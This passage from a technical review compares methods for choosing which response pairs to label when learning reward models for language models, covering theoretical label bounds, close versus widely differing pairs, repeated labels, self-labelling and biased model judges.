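They illustrate the saving with $d$ comparisons that each measure a different feature. All the margins are 1 except the last, which is a small number $\varepsilon$. A rule based only on uncertainty keeps measuring all $d$ features equally until it has settled the last one, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The simpler rule needs only about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 features and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these come to 10,000 and 200 labels. How much of this saving matters depends on the goal, since a mistake on the last comparison produces a gap of only 0.1. A developer who would accept a worst-case gap of that size could stop before settling it.

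Das and colleagues do remove settled prompts in APO-Gen, a version of APO for preferences that needn't follow from a reward. It assumes only that each prompt has one response that no other response beats more than half the time. The learner keeps every preference function in a given class that fits the labels well, and measures the uncertainty of a comparison by how much two of these functions can disagree about it. It discards responses that are clearly worse than another, and removes a prompt when only one response is left. APO-Gen's bound is of order $\sqrt{d_E\log(MT)/T}$, where $M$ is roughly the number of clearly different functions in the class. The *eluder dimension* $d_E$ is the length of the longest series of comparisons in which every answer could still be a surprise after the earlier ones. For the Bradley–Terry model this gives $\kappa d/\sqrt T$, a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$ worse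 than APO's bound.

### Must long weights be so expensive?

Das and colleagues believe that the factor $\sqrt\kappa$ in APO's bound is unavoidable, because the gap is measured in rewards, while labels provide information only about probabilities. They conjecture that the lower bound for all strategies could be raised to $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$.

In the related problem of logistic bandits, where a learner tries one option at a time and sees a yes or a no, theorists did remove a similar factor. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) lists the successive bounds on the total loss over $T$ rounds. The bound was $d\kappa\sqrt T$ in 2010 and $d\sqrt T+\kappa d^2$ by 2020, with $\kappa$ only in the term that doesn't grow with $T$. Das and colleagues point out that this loss is measured in probabilities.

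Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, do measure the loss in rewards. They trace the problem to weak opponents. If one response is 7 points better than a weak opponent and another is 8 points better, they win 99.91% and 99.97% of the time, and telling them apart takes many labels. When the two are compared with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time. Their algorithm therefore periodically replaces the opponent with the latest policy, so that new responses face opponents of similar quality. The number of labels it needs grows only polynomially with the range of the rewards, whereas earlier bounds grew exponentially and researchers had suspected that this was unavoidable. However, they bound the average gap over randomly drawn prompts, so their result doesn't settle the conjecture about the worst case.

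Zhao and Jun's formula gives more direct evidence against it. Suppose any two responses to the same prompt differ in reward by at least $\varepsilon$. APO's bound falls below $\varepsilon$, which would rule out every mistake, after on the order of $\kappa d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. In Zhao and Jun's criterion, we can give half the budget to an optimal design for pairs with margins below 1 and half to an optimal design for all pairs. Their theorem then needs on the order of

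$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}+\kappa d^2$$

comparisons, apart from logarithms, one of which involves the number of pairs. With $d=10$, $\kappa=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two expressions give 10 million and about 100,000. The constants are too large for either number to be realistic, but $\kappa$ no longer multiplies the term that grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A policy can lose a small amount of reward only by confusing two responses that are close in reward, and labels on such pairs are informative. The learner has to find out which pairs are close, however, and for that it needs earlier answers.

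### What feedback costs

When a learner chooses comparisons based on earlier labels, those labels are no longer independent of the choices, and the usual error estimates may fail. Zhao and Jun use estimates that require comparisons to be chosen without looking at the labels, so after the main rounds their algorithm collects a new label for every comparison it made and fits the final reward to the new labels alone. This roughly doubles the number of labels needed. Das and colleagues use an error estimate that allows for adaptive choices, but it is wider by a factor of order $\sqrt d$.

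Waiting for each label is also slow, so for language models Das and colleagues use a practical version of APO that requests labels in batches. It selects the most uncertain comparisons in the pool and updates the matrix only after each batch. In the hard problem with batches of 16, it would include $b$ at most once per batch, so $b$ would get about 6% of the labels instead of half.

The practical version also uses the unweighted information matrix because it takes less computation. As long as the features stay fixed, its choices don't depend on the labels, so a developer could choose every comparison before buying any labels. Experiments with this version test whether better coverage helps, but they can't show what is gained by using earlier answers.

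## Should the learner compare close pairs or pairs that differ widely?

A learner that knows which features it still has to measure can usually choose from many pairs that would measure them. In some pairs the two responses are almost equally good, so the label is close to a coin toss, while in others nearly every labeller would pick the same response. Researchers disagree about which kind to label. Zhao and Jun favour close pairs, but Melikidze and colleagues trained much better language models on pairs that differ widely.

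### The information in one label

A label's weight in the information matrix, $p(1-p)$, depends only on the margin and falls as the margin grows, as the table shows. The last column gives the number of labels a learner needs on one pair, considered alone, before the majority is right 95% of the time.

| Margin | Better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Labels for a reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.249 | about 1,100 |
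| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | about 43 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 11 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 3 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 1 |

For the same $z$, a label at margin 0.1 carries 14 times as much information about the weights as one at margin 4. But the learner needs over a thousand such labels to find out which of the two responses is better, and choosing the wrong one would make the result only 0.1 worse.

The length of $z$ matters too, because two responses can be close in reward for different reasons. Take the toy weights again, with accuracy worth 1 and warmth worth 0.5, and consider three pairs:

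- The responses are equally warm and differ by 0.1 points of accuracy. The margin is 0.1.
- One response is 1 point more accurate and the other is 2 points warmer. The margin is 0.
- One response is 3 points better on both features. The margin is 4.5.

Multiplying $p(1-p)$ by the squared length of $z$ gives 0.0025 for the near-duplicates, 1.25 for the trade-off and 0.20 for the one-sided pair. The near-duplicates and the trade-off are both close pairs, but a label on the trade-off is 500 times as informative by this measure.

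The trade-off also measures how much warmth people would give up for accuracy, which is what matters most for the policy. Its feature difference is perpendicular to the true weights, so labels on it can correct the direction of the fitted weights but not their length. The policy depends only on the direction. But the learner also needs some pairs with a clear winner, because the true weights and their exact opposite both predict a fifty-fifty split on every tied pair.

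If the learner can change only the size of a difference, not its direction, a moderate difference is best. In the previous section's example of a single feature with a true weight of 1, the information per label peaks at a difference of 2.4 points, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

### The case for close pairs

Zhao and Jun's criterion in the previous section follows from their aim to predict the better response in every pair. The learner predicts correctly whenever the error in the fitted margin is smaller than the true margin. With high probability, that error is at most a multiple of the learner's uncertainty about the pair, so the learner must reduce its uncertainty about each pair below a fixed fraction of that pair's margin.

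They also prove a lower bound that depends on the particular problem. Let $\rho^*$ be the smallest value that the criterion can reach. If no margin exceeds 2, any method that can be trusted to get every pair right with probability $1-\delta$, whatever the true weights, needs on average at least

$$0.84\,\rho^*\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

labels. The main term in the cost of their own algorithm is also proportional to $\rho^*$, apart from logarithms, so on such problems there is little room for improvement in that term. The factor 0.84 is eight times the slope of the logistic function at the largest margin. At a largest margin of 6 it drops to 0.02, and the lower bound no longer shows that the algorithm is close to the best possible.

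Their simpler rule favours pairs whose margins are both uncertain and small. The previous section used rough orders of growth to estimate its saving on 99 pairs with a margin of 1 and one pair with a margin of 0.1. We can account for label noise by requiring every fitted margin to lie two standard errors from zero. That takes about 20 labels on each of the 99 easy pairs and 1,600 on the close pair, or 3,600 in total. A rule that estimates all 100 margins equally precisely needs the same 1,600 labels on the close pair but about 2,000 on each easy pair, for a total of 203,000.

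The saving is therefore about 56-fold, although 44% of the cheaper plan's labels still go to the last pair.

### Tests on real and artificial pairs

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They trained only a linear reward, using features from a small frozen language model, Gemma 2. They compared the rule with random selection, D-optimal design, APO, always choosing the pair with the smallest fitted margin, and going through the pairs in random order and choosing the first one whose predicted label is uncertain. Each method requested labels in batches of 50, and they averaged the results over 50 runs.

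Their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five. D-optimal design did well early but improved little after that, while the smallest-margin rule started slowly and caught up near the end. This fits the formula, which combines a term for uncertainty with a term for closeness. At first, the fitted margins are too unreliable to show which pairs are close, so the learner gains more from reducing uncertainty.

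They then checked whether the rewards could pick good responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, they sampled eight responses from another language model, used each fitted reward to choose one, and scored the choices with two large reward models. At all three label budgets, responses chosen with their rule scored higher on both reward models than those chosen with each competitor. The advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some confidence intervals included zero. A reward learned partly from close pairs can therefore help select the best response, but they didn't train a language model on these rewards.

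An artificial test by Zhao and Jun shows how preferring close pairs can go wrong. They created 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty had margins between 0.61 and 1. The other forty had margins below 0.1 and, apart from their small component along the true weights, all measured the same direction. With up to 20,000 labels, the fuller version of their algorithm, which works in rounds, settled more pairs than any competitor, and the smallest-margin rule settled by far the fewest.

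The smallest-margin rule requested nearly all its labels on the forty close pairs, so the learner found out little about the other directions. Those pairs were close mainly because their feature differences were short, only 0.15 times the length of the others. A label on one of them gave roughly a fortieth as much information as a label on an easy pair. A learner that selects only for small margins can't tell such near-duplicates from informative trade-offs.

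### The case for wide pairs

ActiveUltraFeedback, the system that Melikidze and colleagues built, looks for pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. It does so because of the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. The hypothesis is that a language model learns more from the difference in quality between two responses than from how good either one is.

For each prompt, the system collects responses from 30 language models, ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters. A set of small networks predicts the reward of every response. The average of their predictions is the estimate, and the spread gives upper and lower limits. The system then chooses two of the responses and obtains a label. It retrains the networks after every 64 prompts.

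Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules for choosing the pair. *Double reverse Thompson sampling* (DRTS) draws a random reward for each response between its limits and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and takes the response with the lowest. *DeltaUCB* deterministically takes the pair with the largest possible gap, measured from the upper limit of one response to the lower limit of the other.

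Suppose a prompt has three responses. A's reward lies between 2 and 3, B's between 1.5 and 2.9, and C's between −2 and −1. DeltaUCB compares A with C, because their gap could be as large as 5. DRTS compares either A or B with C. Zhao and Jun's rule would compare A with B, because their fitted margin, taken from the midpoints, is only 0.3 and could be wrong by 1.2. The rule would give A and C the lowest priority, since A is better by at least 3 and a labeller would choose it at least 95% of the time.

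The two approaches therefore lead to opposite choices for this prompt. A label on A and C provides almost no information about the reward.

### What happened when the pairs were used for training

Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from the same set of about 60,000 prompts and the same pool of responses. A large language model scored the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions, and the response with the higher average counted as preferred. The researchers used DPO to fine-tune a model with eight billion parameters on each dataset, then tested it on mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and open-ended questions. They also trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

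The table gives the average gap between the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. The last two columns show the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the pair was chosen | Gap in judge's score | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Widest range for the win probability | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
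| Highest rewards in two random draws | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One small and one large Qwen model | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For fine-tuning, pairs that differ widely were far better than random ones. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which choose such pairs, produced better models with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random pairs did with 60,000. Much of the difference in average scores comes from open-ended questions. Without them, DRTS still improves the average by 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random pairs.

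The evidence for reward models is weaker. A reward model needed about 40,000 of the chosen pairs to match one trained on the original dataset, and random pairs also did well. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS and DeltaUCB averaged 0.277 and 0.282, level with the single result for random pairs, although the values in the table for both methods look clearly higher. The advantage in fine-tuning remained when the selection was repeated, with averages of 0.114 and 0.101 and a standard deviation of 0.006.

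The method in the last row of the table pairs a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model with one from a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It collects no labels, so it can't provide any information about what labellers prefer. Its pairs produced the best fine-tuned model but also the worst reward model by a wide margin. Evidently, the qualities that make a pair useful for training the policy differ from those that make its label informative about preferences.

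### Why DPO can gain from an obvious label

The way DPO begins suggests one reason. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference copy against which DPO measures changes. DPO therefore treats both responses in every pair as equally preferred, and every label pushes the model equally hard towards the response it favours, other things being equal. A share $p$ of labels push towards the better response and a share $1-p$ push towards the worse one, so the average push is proportional to

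$$p-(1-p) = 2p-1.$$

Opposing labels cancel 95% of the push at a margin of 0.1, but less than 10% at a margin of 3. Noise does less harm when a learner has many labels and fits them fully, because the learner can infer the size of the margin from the balance between agreeing and disagreeing labels. It benefits less from that balance in a short training run with one label per pair.

Melikidze and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that large gaps give a less noisy signal than comparisons between two strong answers. But their experiments don't isolate the effect of noise, because changing the rule also changes which responses the model learns from. The rule that favors the widest range for the win probability mostly selected small, erratic models, and even its preferred responses averaged only 3.67, compared with 4.52 for random pairs. Some of its poor result may come from mediocre examples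 instead of narrow gaps.

The benefit also depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the test with IPO and SimPO, which use different loss functions from DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed among the best rules, but the pairs of Qwen models lost much of their advantage. Random pairs did far better than they had with DPO, though only with large datasets. So wide gaps alone are not enough for every method. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that the Qwen pairs were too uniform, since they always came from the same two models.

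### Uncertain labels on random prompts

Roy and colleagues, who compare language models on randomly arriving prompts, also favour close pairs, but less strictly than Zhao and Jun. After a short period of uniform sampling, their rule estimates the probability $m_{ab}(x)$ that model $a$ beats model $b$ on a prompt of type $x$. It then draws the pair at random with probability proportional to

$$m_{ab}(x)\,\big(1-m_{ab}(x)\big).$$

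This is the same factor as in the information matrix. If two models are equally good and each beats a third model 90% of the time, the rule assigns 58% of comparisons to the equal pair and 21% to each of the other two pairs. Uniform sampling would assign a third of the comparisons to each pair.

The factor measures how unpredictable the next label is, not how much the learner still has to find out. A pair of equally good models keeps the same weight whether it has been compared 10 times or 10,000. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't account for how many labels a pair already has.

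The rule also samples close pairs at the bottom of the ranking as often as those at the top. Suppose two models are equally strong, two are equally weak, and a strong model beats a weak one 95% of the time. The rule uses 36% of its comparisons on the two strong models, up from 17% under uniform sampling, but it uses another 36% on the two weak ones. Comparing the weak models with each other doesn't help a developer who only wants the best model. Roy and colleagues suggest removing clearly inferior models as a future improvement.

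They prove that the expected average loss, compared with the best policy in a chosen class, is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_N}{T}}$$

apart from logarithms and a factor for the noise in the problem. The *Natarajan dimension* $d_N$ measures how flexible the class is. If prompts fall into eight categories and the policy may choose any model for each, $d_N$ is 8. They also prove that no way of choosing pairs can improve on this order in the worst case. But they give no corresponding bound for uniform pairs, so the theorem doesn't show that their rule is better than uniform sampling. That evidence has to come from experiments.

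In simulations with three or five options and 1,000 comparisons, their rule generally had a smaller loss than uniform pairs when both used the same method of estimation. They then replayed existing comparisons from three public collections:

| Collection | Comparisons bought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, six models | 100 | Accuracy near 80%, against little better than chance for uniform pairs |
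| Chatbot Arena | Not stated | Again much higher accuracy than uniform pairs |
| LMArena, five leading models | 300 | No clear difference, and neither far above chance |

Roy and colleagues measured accuracy at a given budget, so these results don't show how many labels the rule saves. Accuracy here is the share of recorded comparisons in which the learned policy ranked the two models as the judge had, so it tests the ranking of pairs, while the theorem is about finding the best model. The budgets were also very small. On MT-Bench, with six models and eight question categories, the learner had to estimate 40 scores from 100 labels.

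The rule may fail on LMArena because the leading models are almost equally good within each category. Every win probability would then be close to one half, so the rule would give every pair nearly the same weight and sample almost uniformly.

### How much of the disagreement comes from different goals?

Suppose a prompt has four responses with true rewards of 2.5, 2.2, −1.5 and −1.6, which we call A, B, C and D. If the learner has to judge each close pair from its own labels, with 95% reliability, the cost depends heavily on what it wants to achieve:

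- To rank every pair, it needs about 120 labels on A and B, and about 1,100 on C and D.
- To find the best response, it needs the 120 labels on A and B but can ignore the order of C and D.
- To find a response within 0.5 of the best, it could compare A with C and with D and then choose A. Two labels would usually be enough.
- To give DPO a clear example, it needs one label on A and C, or none if it already knows which is better.

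Zhao and Jun pursue the first goal, which they prefer to the worst-case gap. Roy and colleagues want the best option on average, although their rule uses labels on close pairs wherever they occur. Melikidze and colleagues judge a pair by the model it produces in training. The three results are compatible because a label can be very useful for one purpose and nearly useless for another.

With shared features, the first two goals require fewer comparisons than these figures suggest. If comparisons on other prompts have already shown how people weigh accuracy against warmth, the learner may be able to rank A and B without any labels on them. This is the main reason to collect comparisons that involve informative trade-offs instead of trying to settle every close pair separately.

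The algorithms also select different things. Zhao and Jun start with one fixed pair for each prompt and choose which prompts to label. Melikidze and colleagues take prompts as they come and choose two of 30 responses, though they mention choosing prompts as a possible extension. A learner could therefore use uncertainty and closeness to select prompts and still look for a wide gap between the responses to each one, but none of the three papers tests this combination.

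The experiments do agree that choosing pairs just because they are nearly tied is a bad idea. The smallest-margin rule did worst in Zhao and Jun's artificial test. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the rules that ended up comparing two strong responses produced worse reward models and worse policies than random pairs did.

The learner can only compare wide pairs if it has a supply of weak responses. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted DRTS to the 15 largest models in their pool, the fine-tuned model became substantially worse. A pool of ten models, the five largest and the five smallest, remained competitive with all 30. The smaller pool also reduces the number of responses to generate for 10,000 prompts from 300,000 to 100,000.

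## How should the budget be divided among new prompts, repeated labels and different judges?

After choosing a pair, one still has to decide how many labels to buy for it and which judges to use. At the prices Lambert gives, one human label costs as much as a hundred or more judgements from a language model.

### More prompts or more labels per prompt?

In the linear model, a second label on a pair adds exactly as much to the information matrix as a label on a new prompt with the same feature difference, so an optimal design can concentrate a large budget on at most $d(d+1)/2$ comparisons. Real prompts, however, differ in ways that the features don't record. For example, a tax question and a trivia question may each have one response that is a point more accurate than the other, but people may care much more about that difference on the tax question.

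Suppose the learner wants to know how often people prefer the more accurate response, averaged over all such prompts. It buys $K$ labels on each of $n$ prompts, so $T=nK$. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the win probability between prompts, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance of a single label within a prompt. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK} = \frac{K\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}{T}.$$

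For a fixed $T$, this is smallest at $K=1$. If the more accurate response wins 90% of the time on half the prompts and 60% on the other half, then $\sigma_b^2=0.0225$ and $\sigma_w^2=0.165$. A budget of 1,000 labels gives these results:

| Labels per prompt | Prompts | Standard error of the average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.0 points |
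| 50 | 20 | 3.6 points |

With ten labels per prompt, the learner would need about 2,080 labels to match the precision of 1,000 single ones.

This calculation treats new prompts as free. If each new prompt costs $c_p$ and each label costs $c_l$, the best number of labels per prompt is about

$$K^* = \max\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_l}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}\right\}.$$

In the example, if labels cost a dollar each and prompts cost ten cents, the learner should buy one label per prompt ($K^*=1$). If an expert has to write each prompt for five dollars, the learner should buy about six labels per prompt.

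In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) derive the same square-root rule for $K$, the number of responses that a developer samples from the policy for each prompt and scores with a reward model. They bound the sampling error by a term in $1/\sqrt n$ plus a term in $1/\sqrt{nK}$, so one response per prompt is best when only responses cost anything. If processing a new prompt costs $c_p$ and each response costs $c_r$, their bound gives $K^*=(c_p/c_r)^{2/3}$. A prompt that costs eight times as much as a response should therefore get four responses. Separating the two variances, as above, turns this formula into the square-root rule. Tang and colleagues say that they derive no such rule for the number of preference labels. Their formula also applies to a learner that is estimating an average, but this doesn't establish whether repeated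 human labels help in practice.

### What repeated human labels add

Most of the direct evidence comes from evaluation, which uses people's ratings to decide which system is better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compares studies with one rating on each of $n$ documents and studies with two ratings on each of $n/2$. Single ratings consistently gave more stable rankings. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) similarly proves that, to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers, it is best to collect one label each on as many examples as possible instead of taking majority votes on fewer.

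*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measures how quickly the value of repeated labels falls when people label emotions. In one of its three collections, the first additional label on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.58 and the second by only 0.22. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14.

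*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, for some comparisons between two models, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can give a more reproducible result than spending the same budget on more items with fewer ratings each. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for how the same raters behave across items raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

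The disagreement probably comes partly from the measure. One measure in the 2026 study, mean absolute error, compares a model's prediction with people's average rating of each item. Noise in that average tends to increase the measured error on every item, so it doesn't cancel out over many items. A preference learner that uses log-loss avoids this problem because the loss is summed over individual labels and doesn't require a reliable overall label for each pair.

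Noisy labels can still harm training. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled amounts of label noise to a dataset of handwritten digits. As they added more noise, relabelling old examples became more important compared with labelling new ones.

*ResponseRank* (2025) uses a human preference dataset called MultiPref, which has four labels on every pair, but trains on one of the four, drawn at random, to imitate the usual practice. A reward model could also learn from how far the four labellers agree. Suppose this let it match an ordinary model while using 30% fewer pairs. It would then need 280 labels on 70 pairs, while the ordinary model would need 100 labels on 100 pairs. The extra labels would save money only if preparing a new pair cost more than six labels.

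Asking annotators to rate the strength of each preference is a cheaper way to find doubtful labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same response 73.9% of the time when they had originally called it "much better", but 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Much of the variation within a prompt can therefore come from individual annotators' inconsistency, which a label from somebody else would not remove.

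### Buying a label only when the learner is unsure

Some pairs may not need any labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) studies a learner that receives prompts at random and picks two responses to each. It requests a label only if the uncertainty $\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$ is above a threshold $\Gamma$. Each label therefore measures a direction in which the learner's estimate is still uncertain, so the learner requests at most about $d/\Gamma^2$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors.

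Let $\Delta_{\min}$ be the smallest loss that any wrong choice can cause. With a threshold proportional to $\Delta_{\min}/\sqrt d$, Ji and colleagues prove that the number of labels is at most on the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\Delta_{\min}^2},$$

however many prompts arrive. The learner has to know $\Delta_{\min}$ to set the threshold, and the bound leaves out a factor of $\kappa^2$.

A threshold of this kind would solve the hard problem of Das and colleagues even if the learner had no control over which prompts arrive. With $\Gamma=0.3$ and 1 added to the diagonal of $V$, the learner would request 11 labels on good contexts and then skip later good contexts. It would request a label whenever $b$ appeared, until it had ten. In a pool of 1,000, it would look through about 10,000 prompts but request only 21 labels. A uniform learner would need about 10,000 labels to get ten on $b$.

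For language models, Ji and colleagues use ADPO, a practical method that their theory doesn't cover. DPO treats the language model as its own reward model, so ADPO can compute how much more reward the model assigns to one response than to the other. If the difference is below 1.5, ADPO requests a label. Above 1.5, where the model gives one response at least an 82% chance of winning, ADPO trains on the model's own prediction as if it were a human label. (The paper's formula reverses this inequality, but its text and results fit the description here.) Every difference is zero at the start of training, so ADPO initially requests every label.

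With 32,000 labels from a dataset of about 62,000 pairs, ADPO produced a model that averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.66 for DPO with all the labels. But DPO had already reached 58.60 with 35,700 labels, so the remaining labels barely improved its score. Ji and colleagues also tried leaving out the pairs the model was confident about, instead of training on its predictions for them. That version scored at most 58.50 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, slightly worse than DPO with 35,700. The improvement therefore seems to come from training on the model's own predictions, not from choosing better pairs to label. It also depends on a single benchmark, TruthfulQA. On the other five, ADPO averaged 0.3 points less than DPO.

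Relying more heavily on the model's own labels hurt performance. At a threshold of 1.0, ADPO requested only 16,000 labels, and the model's score on school mathematics fell from 27.9 before any preference training to 20.4.

ADPO can also reinforce its own errors. In the hard problem, it would train on its confidently wrong prediction on $b$. The theory's threshold would catch the mistake because it depends on coverage, not confidence.

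### Checking some of the confident answers

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the labelling budget to check pairs on which the model seems confident. The model generates eight responses to each prompt, and a response's consistency is the share of the eight that reach the same final answer. Each pair uses the most consistent response as the preferred one and the least consistent as the rejected one.

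In each of four rounds, CoAct sends 300 pairs to a checker. Some are the pairs with the lowest consistency. Others have high consistency, but the model represents their prompts very differently from prompts for which the checker has already confirmed the model's answers. CoAct trains on the remaining consistent pairs using the model's own labels. It also has the model write new prompts similar to those with confirmed answers.

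Among the consistent pairs that the distance check selected, more than 82% were wrong on each of three benchmarks. Choosing the least consistent pairs from the same group found errors 70% to 74% of the time.

With Llama 3 8B, CoAct reached 43.6% on school mathematics after four rounds, while random selection reached 34.6% and the best competing rule 39.4%. Using only checked labels, without the model's own labels or the new prompts, gave 36.4%. On harder mathematics, CoAct scored 8.5% after the first round, while its competitors all scored about 11%, but it later overtook them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model was too weak at first to label its own responses reliably. When they started from a stronger model that already scored 88% on school mathematics, all the methods finished within 1.3 points of each other.

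They also prove a bound on the benefit of mixing the two kinds of label. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the model's own labels are wrong, each one counts as $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a correct label. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, 3,000 such labels count as 1,920 correct ones, but with $\varepsilon=0.4$ they count as only 120. The bound assumes random errors. Confident errors that cluster on unfamiliar prompts are more harmful, because the learner can't average them out.

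CoAct's results don't directly measure the value of human labels, because the checker was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers. Its consistency score also requires a final answer that the model can reach repeatedly, so it wouldn't work unchanged for qualities such as tact. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a similar division of work with real people and general preferences. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. A reward model with eight billion parameters, trained on 290,000 of the curated pairs, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

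### Which labeller should judge which pair?

Labellers vary in skill, and the same person may be good at judging code and poor at judging legal advice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add this to the Bradley–Terry model. They sort prompts into categories and give each labeller $j$ a *rationality* $\beta_j^{(k)}$ for each category $k$. The probability that the labeller prefers the first response is then

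$$\sigma\big(\beta_j^{(k)}\, z\cdot\theta^*\big).$$

A labeller with $\beta=0$ answers at random, and one with a very high $\beta$ almost always picks the better response. The model assumes that all labellers share the same true weights $\theta^*$, so it covers differences in reliability but not in taste.

A label from this person adds $\beta^2p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ to the information matrix, where $p$ is the probability above. At each step, the algorithm picks the combination of pair and labeller that most increases the determinant of the matrix. This is the D-optimal criterion with the labeller as an additional choice. The table shows the factor $\beta^2p(1-p)$ for three labellers.

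| Labeller's $\beta$ | True margin 0.5 | True margin 1 | True margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 0.28 | 0.0001 |

The most reliable labeller gives the most information on the pair of answers closest in value, but the least on the pair furthest apart, where their choice is predictable. Liu and colleagues' first theorem is that the most rational labeller isn't necessarily the most informative. They conclude that lawyers should not be the only people to compare answers to legal questions. The theorem gives only limited support for this advice, because the other labellers add information by being less predictable, not by having a different point of view.

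It also assumes that every labeller's $\beta$ is known. If the better response wins 73% of the time, the margin could be 1 with a labeller at $\beta=1$ or 0.5 with a labeller at $\beta=2$, so the learner can't infer the margin from the win rate without $\beta$. If the goal is only to identify the better response, the expert is the better choice even at a margin of 3, with a 99.8% chance of being right at $\beta=2$ compared with 95% at $\beta=1$.

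Their main theorem is that, with a large budget, choosing pairs and labellers together gives an information matrix whose determinant is at least as large as when the learner chooses only one and the other is picked at random. When they add a pessimistic policy, its average gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. In practice the learner has to estimate each $\beta$ from earlier labels, and they do this using a dataset that records who gave each label.

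The criterion does not account for what labellers charge. At a margin of 1, a labeller with $\beta=2$ gives about twice as much information as one with $\beta=1$, so the $\beta=2$ labeller would be poor value at five times the price.

A developer can also account for reliability after collecting the labels. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each labeller is and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. On MultiPref, whose labels come from 227 people, this raised a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B's win rate against a reference model from 39.3% to 44.4%.

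### Judges whose errors stop cancelling

Language models are the cheapest judges, but whether to use them depends partly on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares good labels at a dollar each with weak ones at ten cents, though not on preference learning tasks. Weak labels alone were best for budgets up to \$64, good labels alone were best above \$1,024, and a mixture was best in between. Adding more weak labels reduces random error but doesn't remove a judge's systematic bias.

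Active selection can make such a bias worse. Suppose the two responses differ in accuracy by one point on half the prompts and two points on the other half, and the true accuracy weight is 1. People prefer the more accurate response 73% of the time when the difference is one point and 88% when it is two. A model judge detects which response is more accurate but not by how much, and picks it 83% of the time in both cases.

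With random sampling, the judge's two errors cancel and the fitted weight on accuracy is 1. A rule that selects informative comparisons would choose only the two-point differences, since each carries about twice as much information. The fitted weight would then be 0.80, even with unlimited labels. If people's weight on warmth is 0.5 and the learner estimates it correctly, the learner would rank a response that is 1.8 points warmer above one that is one point more accurate, although people slightly favour the more accurate one.

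Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show that this can happen in general. Even if a judge's errors balance out over the original pool, selecting comparisons changes how much each error counts. They therefore model the judge as choosing the first response with probability

$$\sigma(z\cdot\theta + w\cdot\eta),$$

where $w$ describes features that might bias the judge, such as a difference in length, and $\eta$ is the unknown strength of the bias. The learner estimates $\theta$ and $\eta$ together, using some human labels that depend only on $\theta$.

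Some of the judge's labels that seem informative about the reward may actually reflect the bias. Let $A$ be the usual information about $\theta$, $D$ the information about $\eta$, and $C$ the overlap between the two. The information about human preferences that remains is

$$A - C D^{-1} C^\top.$$

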